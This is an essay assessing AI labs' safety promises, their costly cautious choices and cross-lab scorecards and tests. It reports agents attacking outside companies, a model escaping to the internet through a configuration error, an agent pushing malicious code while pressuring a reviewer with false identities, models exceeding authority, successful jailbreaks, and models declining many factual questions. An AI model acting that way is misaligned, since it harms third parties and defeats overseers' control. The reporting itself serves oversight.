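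Two other signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, broke their promises to publish a framework. Neither had published one by June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

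The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

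In August 2024 Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, but that pledge had a different purpose. Safety efforts across a company can include filtering abusive content in ChatGPT, which does little to solve the problem OpenAI created the team to work on.

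The purpose and the amount of this promise need separate ratings. OpenAI weakened the purpose about a year into the four-year pledge. Outsiders cannot verify the amount under either version of the promise, because OpenAI has not published the breakdown they would need. The original wording covers only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a small part of what it has acquired since. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still supply that amount, but no longer to the team that was supposed to use it.

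### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Under the White House commitments, Google promised to publish reports, including safety test results, on all significant new public models within the commitments' scope. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report, and within days it made the model available to free users. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it contained very little about safety. Google published a fuller version near the end of April.

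Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would document the model fully when it became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

The promise set no specific deadline, so Google did not clearly break it. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether and how to use a model, and many had already decided by the time Google published its report, so this promise was also kept late. OpenAI used a similar argument about scope that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. A promise to publish safety reports should define terms like "frontier model" so that a lab can't avoid reporting by choosing what to call a release.

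Google's timing has since improved. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the most severe risks. The Future of Life Institute judged in 2026 that Google DeepMind's model cards were slightly less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but far ahead of most other companies'.

### Anthropic's next safety level

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined safety levels up to ASL-3. The company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to do the same for each later level. The aim was to decide what the next level required before Anthropic had a valuable model waiting for approval.

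In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy and left this promise out. Seven months later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By then it had described in broad terms the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, but it had not set out the detailed tests for early warning signs that the 2023 policy had also promised.

Anthropic's spokesperson responded to criticism by calling the 2023 policy outdated. The spokesperson also said the company had a defined process for making changes and had published descriptions of them. That is true, but the main list of changes omitted this one, which readers could find only in a marked-up copy of the full policy.

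The promise counts as weakened before it applied. This is a milder case than Anthropic's change to the insider rule, because the company made the change well before the release and did part of what it had first promised. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including the sequence of levels that the promise was meant to extend.

### Bans on military use

Several labs once refused military work and now compete for it. The Future of Life Institute collected the dates.

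| Lab | Earlier rule | How it changed | Later military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" | OpenAI removed the phrase in January 2024 and kept a separate ban on developing or using weapons | A deal in February 2026 to supply AI for classified networks |
| Google | Its 2018 principles listed weapons and some surveillance among applications it would not pursue | Google deleted the list in February 2025 | A reported deal in 2026 for the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks |
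| Meta | The terms for its Llama models prohibited military use | Meta made an exception for US agencies and contractors in November 2024, and later for more allies | Battlefield headsets developed with the defence company Anduril |

The institute names Anthropic as a fourth company that reversed a ban, but there is less evidence for this than for the other three. The institute's dated entries for Anthropic begin in November 2024, with a partnership to supply defence and intelligence agencies, and include no earlier ban. Anthropic's general usage policy did prohibit uses such as designing weapons, and in June 2024 the company announced exceptions for selected government agencies, mainly for analysing foreign intelligence. Anthropic loosened its rules, but it is not clear that it ever promised to stay out of military work.

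A ban has no due date, so it is best judged when a customer first wants what it prohibits. The changes at OpenAI, Google and Meta all came shortly before or alongside new defence work, so they count as "weakened before it applied". Google had kept to its list of prohibited uses for years before deleting it, although critics dispute whether its cloud contract with the Israeli government was consistent with that list. Even earlier, the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance.

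Google's leaders defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI for national security, and OpenAI defended it by pointing to adversaries who were adopting the technology. Someone can accept both arguments and still conclude that these companies' published prohibitions may not last once a government wants to buy what they prohibit.

Narrower limits have replaced the broad ones. OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans to its 2026 contract after a public backlash. Google says it supports a consensus against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it did not publicly ask the Pentagon for firm guarantees. Anthropic has so far kept its refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. xAI also pursued defence contracts, but this was not a reversal because it had never prohibited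 them.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

The most disputed promise in Anthropic's history is that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and the company may never have made it. Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years believed it had. They thought it would build powerful models for safety research but would not release anything better than what its competitors already offered.

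The writer Gwern Branwen has said that he discussed Anthropic's release policy with Amodei in October 2022 and came away with the impression that the company would release only "second-best models" and wait for someone else to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, described the same policy in a post that is no longer online. Critics of the company also cite Nishad Singh, another early investor, but his account is known only second-hand. Some Anthropic employees have reportedly said that the company never made an explicit commitment and only described what it was trying to do at the time.

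In its published statements, Anthropic came close to making the alleged promise but did not make it. In *Core views on AI safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. This explains a past decision but does not commit the company to anything in future. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed rival models on most of the common tests. If there had been a promise, Anthropic dropped it then without publicly announcing a change in policy.

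Two matching recollections are stronger evidence than one, but these are not fully independent because Branwen wrote his account after Moskovitz's view was already known. Anthropic's early releases add little evidence. They fit the story, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, but a young company with less money and fewer chips might well have released a weaker model anyway.

Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners took for a promise, made a promise and later changed his mind, or let investors believe something he knew to be untrue. The public record doesn't show which. A change of mind would be understandable, given how much the industry changed after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but people who had invested or taken jobs based on the earlier understanding would still have deserved to hear about it.

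The alleged promise therefore belongs under "impossible to verify", and listing it as broken would be unfair. It still matters to anyone who receives a private assurance from a lab today. At least two well-informed people left conversations with Anthropic's leaders believing in a limit that did not hold, much as others thought the pause commitment was firmer than it was. An investor or recruit who hears such an assurance should ask the lab to publish it. If the lab declines, the assurance is best understood as its current plan.

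### The retreat from pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous thresholds.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a rival. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it would pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching it. According to one of the institute's reviewers, later versions effectively voided that commitment. The same reviewer found that Meta had also backslid on its own, narrower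 pledge to stop.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This lack of neutrality matters more for the grades the reviewers award than for a finding about wording, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

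All four pledges count as weakened before they applied, since none of the labs had announced reaching a point where its old rule would have forced it to stop. The four had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise has no exception for competitors' actions. Because the labs set their own thresholds, a lab could still comply by raising them, but it would break the promise if it went ahead with a model whose risks exceeded its threshold because a rival had done the same.

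The reviewers think that one lab's retreat from its promises encourages others to retreat too. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The order of events only partly supports this. OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic removed its pause commitment, although Anthropic already had such a clause when OpenAI added its own. New laws may have encouraged the later changes, but OpenAI's came before California passed SB 53.

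Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first, and none specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

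### Did labs with better reputations keep more promises?

These cases cannot show what percentage of its promises any lab kept, because critics brought most of them to public attention, and critics rarely publicize a kept promise, such as a report released on time. It is fairer to compare companies on promises that many of them made in the same words.

On those promises, the labs known for safety did better than most of the industry, but Anthropic did no better than OpenAI. Anthropic missed six of the 30 White House indicators and OpenAI missed five. Anthropic compares better when we look at which indicators each lab missed. Three of Anthropic's were for tackling society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, and for educating workers and the public, which have little to do with whether its models are safe. Two of OpenAI's were for failing to report its main model's limitations and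 the uses it was suitable for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all met the Seoul deadline, but so did Meta, which has a much weaker reputation for safety.

Anthropic also made more promises of its own, including the early pause commitment and the plan to define each safety level in advance, so it had more opportunities to fall short. For instance, TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic's trust would choose a majority of the board by that November. In May 2025 the company's website listed only four of the planned five directors, although the trustees may have been partly responsible for the delay.

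A lab that keeps 30 of its 40 promises may have done far more to reduce risk than one that keeps all five of its easy promises, even though the second has the better rate. Reporting only the rate would give labs a reason to promise as little as possible, while reporting only the number kept would reward them for padding their lists. It is better for assessors to publish both figures and to separate promises by how hard they are to keep.

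A lab's reputation does not fully explain which promises it has kept. Labs have mostly kept promises to publish documents or reward people who find flaws, though sometimes late. They have been much less reliable about promises to give up computing power, turn away a large customer or stop developing a model, and this is true of Anthropic as well as its rivals. Anthropic's limits on military use are the clearest exception among these cases. To predict whether a lab will keep a particular promise, it therefore helps to look first at what the lab would have to give up, and then at whether it has ever given up something comparable.

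## What labs gave up for caution

A cautious choice that loses a lab revenue, time or competitive position is usually better evidence of the lab's intentions than a promise. We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much better.

Suppose an assessor gives a lab a 50% chance of being careful, meaning its leaders would accept real losses to reduce risk, and a 50% chance of being ordinary. Suppose also that 95% of careful labs and 90% of ordinary ones would publish a safety framework. Among 100 labs of each kind, 185 would publish one, and 95 of those would be careful. Seeing a framework therefore raises the chance that the lab is careful from 50% to 51% (95 ÷ 185). The inputs in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

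| What the lab does | Careful labs that would do it | Ordinary labs that would do it | Chance that the lab is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Accepts a given delay | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Refuses the same delay | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Pauses after its own AI agents attack another company | 95% | 85% | 53% |

The delay is better evidence of caution than the framework because fewer ordinary labs would be willing to do the same. The pause in the last row was also a sacrifice, but it is weak evidence because almost any company would stop to find out what had gone wrong. An assessor therefore has to ask, for each action, whether an ordinary lab would have done the same thing for another reason.

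| Action in 2026 | Cost to the lab | What prompted it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other federal business | A demand to allow all lawful uses | The refusal appealed to staff and customers |
| April: Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview | Sales to everyone else | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Too few chips to serve a large model widely |
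| August: OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | An attack by its agents, and signs of dangerous cyber ability in a new model | It had to repair its systems anyway |
| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | At least six days | A model got onto the internet without permission | The same, plus fear of regulators |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned October launch | The model exceeded its authority in internal tests | Such a model is a poor product |
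| September: Google restricts access to Gemini 4 Argon | Up to seven weeks of wider sales | The launch of a new flagship model | Companies often launch products in stages |
| September: Meta discloses that it delayed a Muse model | Unknown | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg | The model was not good enough yet |
| November: Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks | A higher internal standard, according to Anthropic | It was waiting for chips |

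### Caution after an incident

OpenAI gave two reasons for its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and it had preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. The pause was partly preventive, since OpenAI had not yet released Astra.

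For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and expand monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time. But on 31 August the company announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after its own models broke into outside organisations during tests. These measures are weak evidence of special caution, for the same reason that OpenAI's are.

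OpenAI's September pause followed another failure, in which a model in training exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His essay announced no immediate slowdown (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*). On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). OpenAI paused less than three weeks later, only after a model had got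 past its safeguards.

The company also put off its stock market listing while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The delay could be a large sacrifice, because a listing can raise tens of billions of dollars. But the company also had ordinary business reasons to wait, since it had just suffered a public security failure and was reportedly missing its revenue targets.

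### Caution before an incident

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest sacrifice a lab made in the months before November. The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, but the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a security risk, so Anthropic's leaders knew they could lose much more. This matters because a loss is evidence of a lab's intentions only if the lab expected it. Government pressure cannot explain the refusal, since the government was pushing Anthropic to agree.

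OpenAI signed its own deal for classified networks the same month. When employees raised concerns about its Pentagon work, Altman told them they did not "get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

Anthropic recovered some of what it lost when its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days of the dispute. The refusal concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a lab that gives up money over those uses could still rush a model it might lose control of.

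The limited release of Mythos Preview bears more directly on catastrophic risk, but it is harder to interpret. A large model is expensive to run, so a lab short of chips might restrict it even if it were harmless. But if scarce chips were the only reason, Anthropic could have sold access to the highest bidders. It instead chose technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. That choice favours the safety explanation, although both reasons may have played a part.

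Google's restriction on Argon did not last long. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports that paying subscribers could already choose Argon in the Gemini app by 18 November, when Google released a newer model. Meta's delay is even weaker evidence of a sacrifice. Zuckerberg mentioned it in September while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. Outsiders cannot estimate what Meta gave up without knowing the length of the delay or the test results behind it.

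OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra falls between the two groups. OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could use the model, but it did so within days of the September incident, and a model that took unauthorised actions would also have annoyed customers. OpenAI limited its loss by having the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on the market by November.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

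Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

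Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that the moves are long-term and affect a substantial share of the teams concerned. Anthropic could be giving up more by moving these researchers than by delaying the model, because they will not simply return to their old work in January. Some of the new work also has commercial value, since better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public.

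InfoQ describes two further restrictions. Anthropic held back the public release of some new frontier models because its misuse filters did not yet meet the standard it wanted for them. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its controls.

Anthropic gives up much less by waiting 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve future ones. During those 14 days, the model can still work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use.

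The wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, which would be the fastest form of self-improvement. If a lab trains such a model every 60 days, a 14-day wait still leaves 46 days in which each new model can speed up research, and the previous model can do the same work during the wait. Under a 90-day wait, the longest Amodei proposes for legislation, the lab would have trained a successor before it could use the first model to speed up research.

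### How much the six weeks cost

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pace of development also supports his view. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

However, the delay applies to only one large training run, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic now reviews the safety of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, so it evidently expects more such advances. Discoveries made during the delay could make the January run better than the November run would have been, so Anthropic would lose less than six weeks of progress in that case.

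The financial cost is also uncertain. If all of Anthropic's 45% revenue growth in the third quarter depended on new models, a six-week delay to the whole growth trend would reduce revenue by about 16%, or roughly $2.7 billion in a quarter of that size. The real loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic's current models remain on sale and it may make up some of the lost time later.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although the price of a newly listed share can move for many reasons. Anthropic had completed its listing eleven days earlier and raised $81 billion, so the news could not reduce what it received for those shares.

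A chip shortage is the innocent explanation that is hardest to rule out. Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivering a very large amount of computing capacity in December, so a January start might have suited it anyway. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that it had planned to start in November. The METR staff working inside the company might be able to settle both points by checking the original schedule and whether the chips for it were available.

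Mowshowitz reasonably summarizes Anthropic's wider record by saying that the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes fails to do the right thing, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see. The November delay was probably a sacrifice to do the right thing. No known failure or government order required it, and moving staff and withholding models would be odd responses to a shortage of chips for one training run.

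### OpenAI's proposal the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how far superintelligent systems can exceed people in capability, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. The second would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each new level of capability.

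A limit like this needs a measure that every lab accepts. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. InfoQ gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. Labs could agree, for example, not to go below 0.7 until they had better ways to monitor their models. But perplexity mainly tracks pre-training, so a lab might stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

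OpenAI gave up nothing by making the proposal, so it should be treated as a statement when applying Bayes' rule. Companies can also narrow their promises when they have to carry them out. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that OpenAI signed contracts with four outside evaluators on 16 November, but on narrower terms than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

OpenAI's use of computing power is better evidence. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had shifted resources towards safety, and Constantin estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% more computing power. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research, a fixed supply of chips would support about 17% less of it (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2). Over a year, that equals losing almost nine weeks, more than the August pause or Anthropic's minimum delay. The monitoring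 began after an incident, but OpenAI keeps paying for it long after a short pause would have ended.

According to InfoQ, Anthropic's Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to his essay that OpenAI began assessing the risks of internal training and deployment in the summer of 2026.

### What rivals did meanwhile

The labs that slowed some of their work kept selling new products. OpenAI's *Safety* page dates the release of GPT-6 Cyber to 5 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, twelve days before Anthropic announced its delay, so Neon was not a response to the delay.

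*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's own announcement, ranks Gemini 4 Neon third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general capability, with a score of 61. Webtekno reports scores of 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Neon therefore beat some of its rivals' leading models, but not their best.

Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* says Neon is 60% cheaper than Google's larger Carbon model, while Webtekno reports that it costs 32% less per task at the default setting. The figures may measure different things, and neither shows how many customers Google won from Anthropic.

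Any customers Anthropic loses because of the November delay will be hard to count before 2027, because the delayed model was never due in 2026. InfoQ quotes a user who had enjoyed using Neon and wanted Google to "crush" both companies, but angry replies on social media do not measure lost sales. Cancelled contracts, or a fall in Anthropic's share of spending after the delayed model's original release date, would be much better evidence.

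### Do calls for regulation protect the leaders?

Both Amodei and Altman want rules that would also bind their competitors. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. A leading lab can afford auditors and lawyers that a small challenger cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% for a company with $50 million in annual revenue.

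According to InfoQ, David Sacks, who previously led AI policy at the White House, disputed Amodei's claim that the rules Anthropic supports apply only or disproportionately to frontier companies. Sacks said that model legislation Anthropic had circulated in Congress covers any model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, about a hundredth of what he says today's leading models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>. Sacks added that the total includes later training, so a start-up that adapted a large open model could face all the legislation's duties, including independent audits and embedded evaluators.

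If Sacks has described the draft correctly, it covers far more than frontier models. Exempting companies with low revenue might help, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. There is also a case for a low threshold, because as training methods improve, developers can produce the same dangerous ability with less computing power. A threshold that suits today's models may soon miss some dangerous ones.

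Other parts of Anthropic's position fit the charge less well. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a government able to block the deployment of any model, including Anthropic's own, that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and he does not want compliance with AI rules to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only protection from competitors would have good reason to ask for a single, lenient federal standard and less liability.

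The effect on competition also depends on the rule. A 60- to 90-day wait before a lab can use its strongest new model for research would mostly slow the leader and could let its rivals catch up. A limit on how capable any model may become could preserve the leaders' position, because challengers would not be allowed to overtake them. Anthropic could answer much of Sacks's objection by supporting a higher threshold for start-ups while accepting the same duties for itself.

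## How the labs compare on scorecards, tests and incidents

A lab can give up revenue to be cautious and still build a model that breaks into another company's systems. An assessor can compare the labs' results using ratings of their practices, tests of their models, and real-world incidents.

Scorecards are the least direct measure of safety. They cover what a lab does to prevent harm, such as publishing a safety framework or inviting outside testers, and a lab can do all of that and still have a dangerous model. Tests are more direct because they show how a model behaves, though only in situations that a tester thought to create. Incidents are the most direct because the harm or near miss has already happened.

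The evidence is less complete for test results and incidents than for company practices, even though results and incidents matter more. Reviewers can grade nine companies on the same list of practices, but few tests cover several labs' newest models, and the public learns only of incidents that someone notices and reports.

### The AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators across six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

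| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

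The other four companies were Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

Existential safety covers how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best grade, a D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing these risks "sensible but entirely inadequate", and several described both companies as "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

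Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade in each domain that matches the reviewer's expertise, and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute converts the letters to numbers (a B is 3.0 and a B- is 2.7), averages the grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains.

With equal weighting, a company's openness about its products counts as much as its preparations for losing control of a model. Going by the letter grades, about 60% of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance and information sharing. The two companies' grades are identical for risk assessment and for existential safety. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control would therefore find much less difference between them than there is in the overall scores.

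The report has a few inconsistencies. OpenAI gets a C in the table but a C+ in the text, for the same score of 2.28. The table is probably right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and all the other letter grades are consistent with rounding down. The institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, although the best grade is lower, and it refers to eight companies just before listing nine.

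None of these slips changes the ranking, but letter grades can make small changes look large. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C+ for a score of 2.31. OpenAI has since lost 0.03 points and dropped a grade. If three reviewers grade a domain and one of them marks a company down by a full letter, its overall score falls by almost 0.06, so a change of 0.03 means very little. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 is much harder to attribute to one strict reviewer. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

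A larger weakness is that the reviewers rely on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It did not try to grade how well the labs protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey it sent to the companies. xAI had answered in every earlier edition, and its failure to respond this time may have contributed to the fall in its score from 1.17 to 0.65. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the domain on current harms, so the two editions are not strictly comparable.

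The grades predate the serious incidents of July 2026, but the reviewers had already found that labs were paying too little attention to the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI had disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use". A few weeks later, experimental models inside OpenAI attacked another company. The reviewers could criticise the timing of OpenAI's external testing because only OpenAI had explained how that testing related to internal use. Other labs may have been doing the same thing or worse.

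### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk, based mainly on their published safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on what they were doing to avert catastrophe, weighting some practices more than others. The table shows their scores from July 2025 alongside results from the two latest editions of the index.

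| Scorecard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 (A+ is 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |

Anthropic ranks first on every scorecard, but the order of the other labs varies. OpenAI is second in the index and in SaferAI's ratings, while AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind second. SaferAI scored OpenAI only two points below Anthropic and Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, and it rated no company's risk management better than "weak".

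AI Lab Watch's category scores help explain Anthropic's overall lead. Anthropic scored 68% for helping safety research and 44% for risk assessment, which together produced more than three-quarters of its total. It scored only 3% for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, and 3% for preparing for extreme security threats. Google DeepMind scored highest in those two categories, but with only 8% and 5%, so no lab had done much about either danger.

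The agreement on first place is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the three scorecards share sources. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its safety frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's records of safety research in its existential safety domain. All three scorecards draw mostly on the same public documents, so Anthropic would score higher on all of them just by describing its work more fully than its rivals do.

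### Tests of several labs' models

When one tester gives several models the same tasks, a lab can't improve its score by describing its precautions well. The index's domain on current harms uses four sets of public tests of this kind, which cover matters like honesty and refusal of dangerous requests. Its reviewers thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best on them, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's did much worse. They also warned that a model can pass these tests by showing "basic functionality" and still do serious harm once people use it.

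The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that safeguards against misuse also differ between labs, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI tested frontier models for two years and got around the protections of every system it examined. Its testers took minutes to find a general way past one model's safety rules, and several hours for a model from the next generation. A lab's newest model may therefore be much better protected than a rival's older one simply because it is newer.

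In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests they had run on each other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic tested its own models and four of OpenAI's in simulations that gave them chances to behave badly. It found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but some jailbreaks worked better on them than on o3. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models made up fewer answers than OpenAI's but declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

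Neither lab came out clearly ahead, and the best and worst behaviour in Anthropic's tests both came from OpenAI's models. Each lab also designed its own tests, so it may have looked for problems it already knew how to prevent. The companies have since replaced all of these models, so the exercise is more useful as an example of method than as a guide to which lab is safer now.

### AISI's runs in July 2026

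AISI produced a more recent comparison by accident while testing whether AI agents could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some went further and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

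AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

AISI ran Mythos 5 and Sol a similar number of times, so the raw totals aren't skewed by one model having far more runs. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and every run were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time.

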